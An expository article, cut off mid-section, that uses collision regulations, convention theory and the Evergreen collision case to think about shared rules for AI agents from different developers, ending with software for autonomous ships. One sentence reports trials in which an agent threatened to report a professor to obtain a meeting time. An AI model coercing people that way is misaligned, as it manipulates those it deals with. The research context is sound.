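# Shared rules of conduct for AI agents from different developers: lessons from collision regulations and naval incident agreements

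## What two strangers need from a shared rule

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on outside systems, such as calendars, shops or code repositories, with limited supervision. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents from different companies now deal with one another directly, often with no common owner and no prior agreement. Ships have met on those terms for much longer. Their crews follow the 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs). In the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on preventing incidents at sea (INCSEA), though they remained adversaries. Both arrangements rest on the idea, which philosophers and game theorists have worked out in some detail, that a rule can make two parties predictable to each other even if neither trusts the other.

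Suppose a restaurant's agent orders vegetables each night from whichever wholesaler is cheapest. Tonight the cheapest is a firm it has never used, whose sales agent comes from another developer. The restaurant's agent cannot read the other agent's instructions, does not know which model runs it, and cannot tell whether it has been told to hold out for a higher price. The two agents are strangers, meaning that neither can inspect the other's design, instructions or aims, and they have no prior agreement. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the retail version of this encounter, in which shoppers and merchants both have agents negotiate for them.

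When two agents have the same principal, that principal can settle any dispute between them. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026), a proposed protocol for agents with different principals, describes what changes when nobody has authority over both. No one can impose a decision, an agent can no longer assume that the other is correct or well-intentioned, and the records of what happened are split between two organisations. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, contrasts blockchains, where independent parties also compete but within a fixed protocol, with agents that may have no norms, standards or goals in common.

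### Two ships head on

Some of what strangers have to settle involves no conflict. Suppose two ships meet head on in open water, and each master (the officer in command) can turn to starboard (right) or to port (left). If both turn to starboard or both turn to port, they pass clear. If one turns to starboard and the other to port, both ships swing toward the same side and the danger remains. Masters who each tossed a coin would mismatch in half of all meetings. A rule that everyone turns to starboard would remove the risk, and so would a rule that everyone turns to port. Neither master much cares which rule it is. This is a coordination problem, meaning that the parties gain by matching their choices and do not gain by misleading each other.

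*Collision Avoidance as a Game of Co-ordination* (1981) criticized the debate over the collision regulations for setting personal experience against very general mathematics, with no agreed criteria for judging either. It called for a formal statement of what a successful rule of the road must do. Much of the material for such a statement already existed in philosophy. David Lewis had given an account of such rules in *Convention* (1969), and his account is still arguably the received view among philosophers, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

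Lewis first defined a convention as a regularity in behaviour that everyone in a population follows whenever a certain situation recurs, expects everyone else to follow, and prefers to follow provided the others do. A later version adds that all this is common knowledge (everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on) and that some other regularity could have served the same purpose. For ships and agents, it is enough to define a convention as a regular way of acting that each party prefers to follow as long as the others follow it.

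None of these definitions mentions goodwill. A master turns to starboard because she expects the other ship to do so, and she expects it because the other master presumably wants to stay afloat and knows what ships usually do. In Lewis's example, a driver who has crossed the United States and seen everybody keep to the right can infer that an oncoming driver has mostly seen the same thing, even if the two have never seen any of the same cars. Penalties add little, since Lewis would drive on the left if everyone else did, "highway patrol or no highway patrol". Even parties who talk beforehand need only declare what they presently intend, since "no one need bind himself to act against his own interest". The argument does require that the other master not want a collision, so a convention gives no protection against someone who means to ram.

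It also requires that both parties identify the same action as the conforming one. Suppose Ann telephoned Ben yesterday, the line dropped, and Ann called back. If Ben telephones Ann today and the line drops again, they could follow yesterday's precedent by having Ann call back or by having the original caller do so. Lewis argues that people mostly notice the same analogies, and that several precedents usually rule out the odd ones. In Oberlin, Ohio, where the exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes, residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. It is much less certain that AI agents from different developers would notice the same analogies. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that agents do not follow all the unwritten rules that people follow, which is a good reason to write the rule down. If the connection between the restaurant's agent and the wholesaler's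 fails halfway through an order, the restaurant gets two deliveries if both agents resend the order and none if neither does. A written rule that whoever opened the exchange resends would tell both agents what to do.

### A crossing, where one ship must lose time

The Oberlin convention gives the two parties different things to do. This difference matters little when ringing back takes no effort, but much more when one party has to accept a loss. Suppose two ships approach on crossing courses. If one gives way and the other holds its course, the first loses 1 through delay and the second loses nothing. If both give way, they interfere with each other's manoeuvres and each loses 2. If neither gives way, they collide and each loses 100.

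| Cost to A, cost to B | B gives way | B holds on |
|---|---|---|
| A gives way | 2, 2 | 1, 0 |
| A holds on | 0, 1 | 100, 100 |

In this mixed-motive situation, the parties share an interest in avoiding disaster, but each would rather the other gave way. If one ship gives way and the other holds on, neither would do better by changing its choice. But without a rule, two strangers have no way to know which of them should give way. The best they can settle into is a mixed equilibrium, in which each gives way with some probability *p* that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. The expected loss is 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from giving way and 100(1 − *p*) from holding on. The two are equal when *p* = 99/101, about 98%. Each ship then loses about 1.98 per meeting on average, and both hold on with probability (2/101)², which is one collision in about 2,550 meetings. Both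 ships give way in 96% of meetings, and the resulting hesitation accounts for nearly all of the average loss.

Now suppose that both masters can see some fact that assigns the roles, such as which ship has the other on its starboard side, which the collision regulations use. The ship that has to give way loses 1, and would lose 100 if it held on. The other ship loses nothing, and would lose 2 if it gave way as well. Neither gains by disobeying. A ship that has each role half the time loses 0.5 on average. No other rule could reduce the total loss, because at least one ship has to give way.

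Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974, and the term first appeared in a paper by Rosenthal that year (Forges and Ray, 2024, *‘Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies’*). In the standard version, a mediator draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if, for every instruction a player might receive, no other action would give the player a better result on average, provided the others obey. Ships need no mediator because the geometry of their meeting selects the combination of actions, as a traffic light does at a road junction.

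With the numbers used here, the crossing rule passes Lewis's test for a convention, which requires an outcome in which nobody would have been better off if any single party, oneself or the other, had acted differently. The ship that gives way loses 1, and would lose 2 if the other also gave way. In the game known as Chicken or Hawk-Dove, the party that yields would do better if the other yielded too, so the outcome fails the test. The economist Robert Sugden argued that such games can still have conventions, for instance that whoever already holds a disputed item fights for it and the other defers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out this argument among several objections to Lewis. The difference matters in practice for a rule among strangers because, unlike the ship that gives way in the crossing, the party that defers under Sugden's rule always has a reason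 to wish the other would break it.

Lewis observed that the confidence needed to make conforming worthwhile depends on the payoffs. With the same numbers, it also depends on the ship's role. The crew of the ship that must give way should do so unless they are more than 98% sure that the other ship will give way too, so they can obey the rule while knowing almost nothing about the other ship. The crew of the ship that must keep its course and speed need to be 98% sure that the other ship will give way. They don't have to think the other crew is friendly, but they must think it is competent and awake.

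Laboratory subjects fall short of that. In one Chicken experiment that Forges and Ray review, players followed about 75% of the recommendations that it was in their interest to follow. If the other ship complies 75% of the time, a ship that holds on loses 25 on average, and one that gives way loses 1.75. Mariners probably comply more often than these players did, since another experiment in the same review found that people disobeyed more when they had little to lose by it, and a ship has a great deal to lose in a collision. That experiment also found that people obeyed less as the payoffs grew more unequal, so a rule that always favours the same side may be followed less often.

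### When the rule stops enforcing itself

A party may gain by threatening to ignore the rule. If one master can convince the other that she will hold her course regardless, the other's best reply is to give way, because giving way loses 1 and a collision loses 100. The master who threatens then loses nothing in every meeting, instead of 0.5 on average. If both try it, they collide. Such a threat would gain nothing in the head-on meeting, so a rule must do more in mixed-motive situations than in coordination problems. Software agents can use the tactic too. In trials reported in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (Chugh, Singh and colleagues, 2026), an agent that threatened to report a professor sometimes got the meeting time it wanted.

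A party may also fail to see the fact that assigns the roles. Suppose each ship independently misreads its role with probability *e*. A ship that believes it should hold on meets one that gives way with probability 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*). Once *e* passes about 1%, this falls below the required 98%, so a careful master does better to give way whichever role the rule assigns, and the rule is no longer self-enforcing. A fact that one side merely asserts is an even weaker basis for assigning roles, because the side that benefits can assert it falsely.

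The crossing rule works even between partners who will never meet again, because each benefits from obeying it within that single meeting. Rules that ask one party to accept a burden purely for the other's benefit don't work between such partners. Sugden's example is two academics who exchange houses every summer. Each would find it easier to leave a mess, but doing so would put next summer's exchange at risk. Admitting fault after an accident similarly burdens one party for the other's benefit. With AI agents, the problem can arise even between regular partners, because, as *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) observes, most agent systems treat every interaction as stateless and keep no memory of how a partner behaved before. The restaurant's agent could order from the same wholesaler every night for a year and still have no record of the wholesaler's past conduct.

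### Four jobs for a rule

A rule for strangers may therefore need to do up to four things. The first is to assign roles based on a fact that both parties can observe and neither can easily fake. This alone reduces the loss from the crossing from 1.98 to 0.5. The second is to make state and intention visible, so that each party can check which role it has and whether the other is following its assigned role. A ship can use lights and sound signals, and an agent can declare what it is about to change before changing it. The 1% margin for error shows how much this matters.

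The third job is to say what to do when the other party fails. A master told only to keep course and speed will do so into a collision if the other master is asleep, so the rule has to say when to stop relying on the other ship and how to act then. The fourth is to establish what happened after an incident and attach some consequence to it. Chugh and colleagues want their shared infrastructure for agents to include investigation, to deter violations. Qian and colleagues want every consequential action to be traceable across organisations, so that each principal can independently verify who decided what and on what information. Even if two parties never meet again, such a record lets others take a breach into account when they deal with the offender.

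## The collision regulations that human crews follow

Britain and France agreed on a common set of steering rules in 1863, and other maritime countries soon adopted them. English judges were soon deciding when a master could depart from the rules. In the UK Supreme Court judgment *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, Briggs and Hamblen (2021) quote a test based on an 1866 decision. The present rules are part of a treaty, the *Convention on the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea* (1972), which came into force on 15 July 1977 and replaced the 1960 rules. Governments have since amended the present rules several times, mostly on lights, signals and traffic lanes. The list of amendments in the Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Navigation Safety* (2016) includes no change to the crossing rules.

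The rules cover everything from a dinghy with an outboard motor to a supertanker. Two crews that meet may be professionals or amateurs and may share no language, so the rules have to rely on what any crew can see or hear.

### Detecting the risk

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper look-out at all times by sight, hearing and any other suitable means. This wording implies that someone is on board to look and listen, which creates a difficulty for the 2026 international code for autonomous ships. Under Rule 7, the crew must use all available means to determine whether there is a risk of collision. If in doubt, they must assume that there is one.

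The main test for risk of collision is whether the other ship's compass bearing, the direction in which it appears, stays the same. Suppose your ship is heading north at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour), and another ship, 4 nautical miles to the north and 4 to the east, is heading west at the same speed. Its bearing is 045 degrees, or north-east. Ten minutes later each ship has covered 2 miles, and the other ship is 2 miles north and 2 miles east of yours. Its bearing is still 045, but the distance has fallen from 5.7 miles to 2.8. After 20 minutes the ships collide. Their closest point of approach, the smallest distance they will reach if neither changes course or speed, is zero.

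A crew can make this test without knowing the other ship's speed, destination or intentions. Both crews can also find the same evidence independently, because if the other ship stays north-east of you, you stay south-west of it. A changing bearing is less conclusive, because under Rule 7 a risk of collision may remain when the other vessel is very large, is towing something or is close.

### Which ship gives way

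Three rules cover meetings between two power-driven vessels in sight of each other. Rule 13 requires an overtaking vessel to keep clear of the one it is overtaking. Rule 14 requires two vessels meeting head on to turn to starboard. Rule 15 covers every other meeting on a steady bearing. Under it, the vessel that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel, which must keep out of the way and, if possible, avoid crossing ahead. The other is the stand-on vessel, which must at first keep its course and speed. In the example, the other ship is to starboard, so your ship gives way.

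At night the crews can tell these roles from the lights. A ship carries a green sidelight to starboard and a red one to port, each visible from dead ahead to 22.5 degrees behind the beam (the line straight out from the ship's side). A white sternlight covers the remaining arc, and white masthead lights show forward.

| Meeting | What a crew sees of the other ship | What the crew must do |
|---|---|---|
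| Overtaking | White sternlight, no sidelights | Keep clear |
| Head on | Masthead lights in line, both sidelights | Turn to starboard |
| Crossing, other ship to starboard | Red sidelight | Keep clear |
| Crossing, other ship to port | Green sidelight | Keep course and speed at first |

The crews do not have to exchange messages to settle who does what, and neither can easily escape the duty to give way by manoeuvring. A vessel that begins by overtaking must keep out of the other's way until it is past and clear, even if it later draws alongside and seems to be crossing. A crew unsure whether it is overtaking must assume that it is, and a crew unsure whether a meeting is head on must assume so too. In both cases, the crew in doubt has a duty to act.

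Sound signals mostly announce a manoeuvre that a ship is already making. One short blast means the ship is turning to starboard, two mean it is turning to port, and three mean its engines are running astern. Five or more rapid blasts mean the crew do not understand the other ship's intentions or doubt that it is doing enough to avoid a collision. The main exception is overtaking in a narrow channel when the ship ahead would have to make room. The overtaking ship then signals a request, and the ship ahead signals its agreement.

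### Vessels that cannot easily manoeuvre

Assigning roles by position alone would fail if the ship to a cargo ship's port had lost its steering and could not give way. Rule 18 therefore ranks vessels by their ability to manoeuvre. A power-driven vessel keeps out of the way of sailing vessels, vessels engaged in fishing, vessels whose work restricts their movement (such as cable layers), and vessels "not under command", meaning unable to manoeuvre because of an exceptional circumstance. A sailing vessel keeps out of the way of the last three, and a fishing vessel, so far as possible, of the last two. Most vessels should also avoid impeding a deep-draught ship that has little room to leave its course. The overtaking rule takes priority over this ranking, so a yacht that overtakes a tanker keeps clear of it.

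Crews signal these conditions to other ships. A vessel not under command shows two red lights at night and two black balls by day. A vessel restricted by its work shows red, white and red lights in a vertical line, or a ball, a diamond and a ball. A ship's role here depends on what its crew declares, which is easier to fake than a bearing. But the definitions are narrow, and anyone watching may notice if the ship manoeuvres normally.

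### Why no ship stands on in fog

These roles apply only when one crew can see the other vessel by eye. When fog or heavy rain prevents this, Rule 19 applies, and neither vessel is the stand-on vessel. Radar can show another ship's position and movement, but not the lights and shapes that identify a fishing boat or a disabled ship. A crew also cannot tell whether the other ship has detected them, so they cannot rely on it to give way.

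Each crew must therefore travel at a safe speed and take its own avoiding action in ample time. So far as possible, it must not turn to port for a vessel ahead of the beam, unless it is overtaking that vessel, or turn towards a vessel abeam or behind. These restrictions make it less likely that two independent manoeuvres will cancel each other. A crew that hears a fog signal apparently from ahead must slow to the minimum speed at which the ship still steers, and stop if necessary, unless it has established that there is no risk of collision. Both ships may lose time under Rule 19, as they did when both gave way in the earlier crossing game. The rule allows for this because crews in fog cannot see what they would need to know to determine which ship should give way.

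### Early and substantial action

Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take early and substantial action to keep well clear. In the clear-weather example, if your ship turns 45 degrees to starboard at once, it passes behind the other ship, and the closest point of approach is about 2.2 miles. The same turn ten minutes later, when the ships are half as far apart, gives about 1.1 miles. Because the ships have equal speeds and were going to collide, the closest approach equals the distance between them at the moment of the turn multiplied by the sine of half the angle turned.

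| Turn to starboard | At once | After 10 minutes | After 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 0.5 miles | 0.2 miles | 0.1 miles |
| 45 degrees | 2.2 miles | 1.1 miles | 0.5 miles |
| 90 degrees | 4.0 miles | 2.0 miles | 1.0 mile |

These figures are for instantaneous turns. A loaded ship takes time to respond, so waiting is worse than they indicate. After ten minutes, your ship would need to turn about 100 degrees to recover the original 2.2 miles.

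An early turn of 10 degrees might be enough to avoid the collision, but the other crew could easily miss it. Five minutes later, your bearing from their ship would have changed by less than two degrees, and they would still see your green sidelight. With a 45-degree turn, the bearing would have changed by about ten degrees in the same time, and they would see your red sidelight instead. Rule 8 therefore calls for a change large enough for the other crew to notice readily, by eye or by radar, rather than a series of small ones. A large turn shows the stand-on crew that they can keep relying on the rule.

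### When the other ship does not give way

The crew of the other ship, the stand-on vessel, see your ship to port and must keep their course and speed. The margins in the table depend on this. Rule 17 allows the stand-on vessel to manoeuvre to avoid a collision as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action. Once the two are so close that the give-way vessel cannot prevent a collision alone, the stand-on vessel must act. The give-way vessel's duty to keep clear continues throughout.

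The middle stage is the hardest. Suppose ten minutes have passed and your ship has done nothing. The other master loses patience and turns 45 degrees to port just as you turn 45 degrees to starboard. The two ships now point at each other, 2.8 miles apart, and will collide in about seven minutes. To prevent this, under Rule 17 a stand-on vessel acting early in a crossing should, if circumstances allow, not turn to port for a vessel on its port side. The stand-on vessel's master must still decide when to act. Acting too soon can cancel out a late manoeuvre by the other ship, and waiting leaves less room to escape.

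When governments wrote Rule 17, they disagreed about whether the stand-on vessel should have to act as soon as the other vessel's failure to give way was apparent. One draft required it to act, but delegates voted 21 to 7 for a Dutch draft that only permitted it to. Teare (2022) recounts the vote in a later judgment in the Evergreen case and notes that English courts have held that good seamanship may sometimes require a master to act at this stage. A master who reads only the text of Rule 17 may therefore underestimate the duty.

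Rule 2 supplements every other rule. Under its first part, following the rules does not excuse a crew from taking the precautions that ordinary seamanship requires. Its second part allows a crew to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. English courts read this permission strictly. The test that Briggs and Hamblen quote requires clear proof that obeying the rule would have caused the danger, and the action must itself be good seamanship. A master cannot ignore the crossing rule just because another manoeuvre seemed more convenient.

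### The collision off Jebel Ali

In the Evergreen case, the crews of two crossing ships had more than 20 minutes to act. On the clear night of 11 February 2015, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates along a dredged channel. The loaded tanker Alexandra 1 was waiting outside for the pilot, who was still aboard the Ever Smart. The tanker was moving across the approaches at one or two knots, with the container ship on its starboard side. Once the ships were in sight of each other, their bearings barely changed.

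The tanker's master overheard port control telling a tug to pass behind a waiting tanker and thought the instruction was for the Ever Smart. He expected the Ever Smart to turn to port, so he did not make his own planned turn towards the channel. After dropping the pilot, the Ever Smart accelerated on the wrong side of the channel without keeping a look-out and struck the tanker at 12.4 knots. The crossing rules require no conversation between ships, and in this case a misunderstood radio exchange made matters worse.

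Two rules seemed to apply. Rule 15, on crossing vessels, required the tanker to keep clear. Rule 9 required a vessel following a narrow channel to keep to the channel's starboard side, and the tanker was preparing to enter one. The High Court and the Court of Appeal held that the crossing rules did not apply, partly because applying two sets of rules at once would confuse mariners. They added that the tanker's course varied too much for it to count as a crossing vessel.

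The UK Supreme Court reversed both conclusions in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (2021). A steady bearing is enough for the crossing rules to apply, even if the approaching ship's course is erratic. Almost any crew can check a bearing with a compass, but they may miss changes in another ship's heading, especially at night. Had the crossing rules not applied, each master would have had to choose a seamanlike action without knowing what the other was likely to do. The justices thought it safer for both to know which ship must keep clear.

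On the second question, the Court held that the channel rule overrides the crossing rules only where there is express provision or "compelling necessity". Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, explains that a ship passing across a channel entrance remains subject to the crossing rules, while a ship on its final approach, already adjusting its course to enter on the starboard side, follows the channel rule. The Alexandra 1 was still waiting to enter, so it had to give way under the crossing rules.

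The Court reconciled the two sets of duties by reading "course and speed" flexibly. A stand-on vessel may follow a bend in a channel or slow down for a pilot, provided the give-way vessel can reasonably see what the stand-on vessel is doing. The Ever Smart could therefore stand on while keeping to the correct side of the channel. This answer is workable but was not obvious. Four judges in the lower courts had disagreed with it, and Teare, who had tried the case, called the Court's explanation "novel".

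### Dividing the blame

The Supreme Court sent the case back to Teare to decide how much each ship was at fault. In his second judgment, he set times for duties whose timing the rules leave open.

| Minutes before the collision | Event or duty, as Teare found it |
|---|---|
| 23 | The ships come into sight of each other |
| 18 | The tanker's master should recognise the steady bearing |
| 13 | Latest time for the tanker to make an early and substantial turn |
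| 10 | The Ever Smart strays to the wrong side of the channel |
| 6 | The Ever Smart's crew should realise that the tanker is not giving way |
| 4 | The tanker can no longer avoid a collision alone, so the Ever Smart must act |
| 0.5 | The Ever Smart turns hard to starboard, too late |

On these findings, there were about two minutes when the stand-on vessel was free to act and the give-way vessel could still have prevented the collision.

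English law requires each ship to bear the loss in proportion to its fault. The court weighs how blameworthy each fault was and how much it contributed to the collision and the damage. Before an Act of 1911, if both ships were at fault, each could recover half its loss from the other, however unequal the faults. The modern rule also covers collisions between more than two ships. In one three-ship collision recorded in the CML CMI Database, the court divided responsibility 5:5:2.

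Teare had originally put 80% of the liability on the container ship Ever Smart and 20% on the tanker Alexandra 1. Seven years after the collision, with the tanker now found in breach of the crossing rule, he changed the split to 70% and 30%. The Ever Smart, the stand-on ship, still bore the larger share because it had kept no look-out, had been on the wrong side of the channel and had sped up, while the tanker had been waiting much as port control probably expected. The tanker's losses were about $9.3 million and the container ship's about $2.5 million. With one claim set against the other, before interest and costs, the Ever Smart's owners owe about $5.8 million instead of $6.9 million. Breaking the crossing rule cost the tanker's side roughly $1.2 million.

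This enforcement is slow, but it gives owners a financial reason to demand compliance from crews who may never meet the same ship again. Enforcement also depends on good evidence. Both ships carried voyage data recorders, which preserved their movements and the voices on their bridges, so the parties could agree on a reconstruction. Teare suggests that such devices may be why collision trials, once almost weekly in the Admiralty Court, are now rare.

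Ships under way also use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their name, along with their position, course and speed from satellite positioning. Equipment on another ship can use this data to calculate the closest point of approach and sound an alarm. AIS data does not determine which ship must give way and which must stand on, and small craft may not carry the system. It also relies on each ship's report of its own movements, whereas radar and compass bearings let the other crew take their own measurements. Off Jebel Ali, the tanker's AIS was not working and the Ever Smart's crew had set their radar's automatic plotting to track the pilot's launch, but either crew could still have taken a bearing.

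Such failures are common in the accident record. Uğurlu and Cicek (2022), in *Analysis and assessment of ship collision accidents*, studied 513 collisions that had happened since 1977. They used a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the combinations of causes that could produce it, to estimate the importance of 39 primary causes. They found that violations of the COLREGs were the most important factor. This suggests that better compliance would prevent many collisions, but a sample of accidents cannot show how often crews break the rules without colliding. The result also follows partly from the rules themselves, which require a proper look-out, a safe speed and timely action, so investigators will find a violation behind most collisions between ships that could see each other.

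### What the rules leave to judgement

The rules do not put numbers on terms such as "early", "substantial", "well clear" and "good seamanship". This lets the same rule serve a dinghy and a tanker but makes it harder to apply. In the Evergreen case, the court's expert mariners first said that the tanker should have turned 18 minutes before the collision, then that 15 minutes would have been the latest reasonable time. After seeing new plots, the judge, Teare, settled on 13 minutes. The experts advised a passing distance of at least three cables (0.3 miles), which the tanker's lawyers called a "counsel of perfection". Eight such experts assisted the judges over four hearings, whereas the masters had to decide within minutes, relying on training and experience needed to apply the rules but not set out in them.

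The rules are also written for pairs of ships. If a third ship is added to the worked example, 4 miles north and 4 miles west of you and heading east at 12 knots, all three will reach the same point in 20 minutes. The rules require you to keep your course for the ship on your port side but turn for the westbound ship on your starboard side. The westbound ship must keep its course for you, but must also turn to starboard because it is meeting the eastbound ship head on.

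Briggs and Hamblen's reading of Rule 17 can resolve this conflict, because it allows a stand-on vessel's course to include a manoeuvre that another rule requires. If all three ships turn 45 degrees to starboard at once, every pair passes at least 4 miles apart. This works only if each crew sees both other ships and understands why they are turning. With a shoal to starboard or a fourth ship nearby, the same turns might be unsafe, and the rules give no general procedure for finding a safe combination. Human crews then rely on seamanship, but programmers of autonomous vessels have to specify what the software should do.

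## Programming autonomous vessels to follow the collision regulations

Programmers have to choose numbers to turn a phrase such as "early and substantial action" into software. Several research groups have done this for the main steering rules. Small autonomous vessels running one group's software have met on a lake and passed each other without breaking the rules it encoded, but both vessels ran the same software in every meeting.

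### One encounter, step by step

Suppose software steers your ship in the earlier crossing example. Your ship is heading north at 12 knots, and the other ship, to the north-east, is heading west at the same speed. The software first has to detect the other ship, using radar, cameras or AIS broadcasts, and estimate its position and velocity.

It then predicts how close the ships will come. If *r* and *w* are the other ship's position and velocity relative to yours, the time to the closest point of approach is −(*r* · *w*)/|*w*|². Here *r* is (4, 4) miles and *w* is (−12, −12) knots, which gives 96/288 of an hour, or 20 minutes, and a closest distance of zero. Small errors matter, because if the other ship is really making 11 knots, the two will miss each other by about a quarter of a mile.

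Next, the software classifies the meeting. *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) treats it as head-on if the other vessel is within 10 degrees of the bow and its heading is within 10 degrees of opposite. If the other vessel is between 10 and 112.5 degrees to starboard and heading across, the paper treats the meeting as a crossing in which the software's own vessel must give way. At 112.5 degrees, a ship's sidelight ends and its sternlight begins. In the example, the other ship is 45 degrees to starboard, so your ship gives way. The software must then choose a manoeuvre and keep checking until the danger has passed.

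An encounter's classification can depend on small differences in the vessels' headings. When Dietrich and colleagues set up model vessels in a tank to meet head on or crossing, such differences at the start often changed the type of encounter.

### A rule that a computer can check

For years, researchers claimed that their software complied with the COLREGs without saying what compliance meant. Woerner, Benjamin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Protocol Evaluation for Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, listed seven papers that did this. One of the planners they reviewed never turned to port in a head-on meeting, but might turn to starboard too slightly for the other crew to notice. They proposed a "road test" for autonomous vessels, which would score each encounter from 0 to 100% on every applicable rule and assess safety from how closely and at what angles the vessels passed. They left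 the certifying authority to set the pass mark.

A newer approach is to write each rule as a formula that is either true or false of a recorded voyage. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Their formula for a give-way vessel has this form:

*Always: if a persistent encounter begins, then eventually, within a set time, the vessel makes the required turn, and eventually, within a longer set time, it is no longer on a collision course.*

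"Always" means the test applies at every moment of the voyage. An encounter exists when the other vessel is in the relevant position, has the relevant heading and is on a collision course. It is persistent if it lasts long enough to rule out a momentary alignment. Programmers must define the position, heading, collision course and duration numerically.

| Term | What it settles | Value |
|---|---|---|
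| Protected zone | Radius of the circle around each vessel that must not overlap the other's | 900 metres |
| Time horizon | Vessels must be closing fast enough to cover the distance between them in this time | 420 seconds |
| Persistence | How long the encounter must last before the duty arises | 60 seconds |
| Time to manoeuvre | How long the vessel then has to turn | 75 seconds |
| Size of turn | Smallest change of course that counts | 20 degrees |

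The vessel has twice the time to manoeuvre, or 150 seconds, to get off the collision course.

In the worked example, the formula would not count the ships as being in an encounter for the first 13 minutes, until they were 2 miles apart and seven minutes from collision. The duty to turn arises with six minutes left, and the turn is due by the time 4 minutes 45 seconds remain. The ships must be off their collision course with 3 minutes 30 seconds left, just before their protected zones would touch. If your ship turned instantly at the six-minute mark and kept its speed, it would need to turn about 70 degrees to keep the zones apart, whereas 20 degrees would have been enough at the start of the example.

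Mariners could dispute these values. In the Evergreen case, Teare held that the tanker should have turned at least 13 minutes before the collision, but the tanker was heavily loaded and barely moving. The minimum turn is also small. In a faster meeting, a 20-degree turn can satisfy the whole formula, but Woerner and colleagues report that common practice is at least 30 degrees and that courts have required at least 35 for a turn to be readily apparent. A vessel could pass the test and still bear part of the blame in court. The formula also applies only to the give-way vessel in meetings between two power-driven vessels. It doesn't cover the stand-on vessel's harder judgement of when to stop relying on the other vessel to give way.

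The formula's advantage is that anyone can see these choices, argue about them and change them. It also shows by how much a vessel meets or misses the requirement. A turn of 15 degrees is 5 degrees short of the required 20, or about six seconds of turning at the simulated vessel's top rate of 0.86 degrees per second. Müller and colleagues convert the other terms to seconds in a similar way. When the formula requires two conditions together, the overall margin is the smaller of the two. When a condition has to be met at some point within a period, the margin is the largest one reached during that period.

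### How planners choose a manoeuvre

*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that works directly with velocities. For each nearby vessel that is due to pass too close too soon, the planner finds the velocities of its own ship that would lead to a collision. These form a cone, which the planner widens to allow for errors in the other vessel's estimated position and speed. The collision regulations determine which side of the cone the new velocity must lie on. The planner picks the permitted velocity closest to the one it would otherwise use, and stops the ship if no velocity is permitted. A velocity outside every cone avoids a collision if the other vessels keep their course and speed and the errors stay within the assumed limits. The first condition fails in a head-on meeting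 when the other ship turns as the regulations require, although its turn should widen the gap.

Model predictive control looks further ahead, using a mathematical model of the ship to compare many sequences of commands over a fixed period. The planner carries out the first command of the best sequence, then repeats the calculation. Programmers can forbid any plan that breaks a rule, which ensures compliance within the model but leaves fewer manoeuvres to choose from. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that instead penalises rule-breaking, so it can still act when no compliant manoeuvre exists. Both designs depend on accurate predictions of what the other vessel will do.

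Müller and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which software learns to steer by trial and error in simulation. Their software gained 3 points for reaching its destination and lost 6 for breaking the formula. When they trained it on random encounters, it complied in 95.7% of 10,000 test runs, but in 79% of those runs no duty to give way arose. Where one did, the software complied only 78.3% of the time.

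To improve compliance, the researchers used falsification, an automated search for situations in which the software fails. The search varied the movements of the other vessel, which also had to obey the rules, to make the margin as small as possible. The software then trained on the hardest cases. Where a duty arose, compliance increased to about 90% in random encounters and from 36% to 72–73% in encounters that the search had produced. But the software reached its destination in fewer than half of the random runs, compared with 75% before.

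With the losses assumed in the earlier crossing game, a stand-on crew needed to be 98% sure that the other ship would give way. Compliance of 90% is below that threshold, though many of the failures may be turns that were only late or too small. Training alone cannot guarantee any particular rate of compliance. Müller and colleagues suggest a safeguard that replaces any non-compliant command with one from a controller that has been proved safe, but they leave that controller to future work.

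### Monitoring another vessel

A monitor checks whether an encounter that calls for action is developing, while other software steers the vessel. Dietrich and colleagues' monitor uses reachable sets, regions that contain nearly all the positions, headings and speeds the other vessel could have over the next 2.5 seconds. To build them, the researchers ran a model vessel about 100 times and measured how water and waves disturbed it. They then simulated 1,500 runs using the measured range of disturbances, drew the sets around those runs, and checked the sets against 1,500 more. The monitor triggers an evasive turn as soon as any state within the sets would count as an encounter.

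The resulting guarantee is statistical. At least 95.5% of the other vessel's possible paths should stay inside the sets, with a one-in-a-billion chance that the sample was misleading enough to make this false. The guarantee assumes that the vessel's disturbances and steering follow the same distributions as in the simulations. In 60 later trials in waves, the disturbances went outside the assumed range twice. The simulated helm commands were random, so they may not match the way a helmsman steers deliberately. The designers also need a model of each type of vessel in advance, which is difficult when the vessel is unfamiliar.

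In the tank, the reachable-set monitor detected all 40 encounters and no vessels collided. A monitor that relied on a single predicted path missed two of eight head-on encounters in waves, and three of the eight ended in collision. The common method, which calculates the time to closest approach, missed one of ten head-on encounters in waves, and one of the ten ended in collision, but it did as well as reachable sets in the crossings. The numbers are small, but they support planning for a range of actions by the other vessel.

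### Twenty meetings on a lake

Trevisan and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, tested their planner outdoors at Delft University of Technology. They used two prototype vessels, each 0.9 metres long and weighing about 15 kilograms, with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second. The vessels sent each other their positions and velocities over WiFi instead of detecting other traffic with sensors. They did not share destinations or plans.

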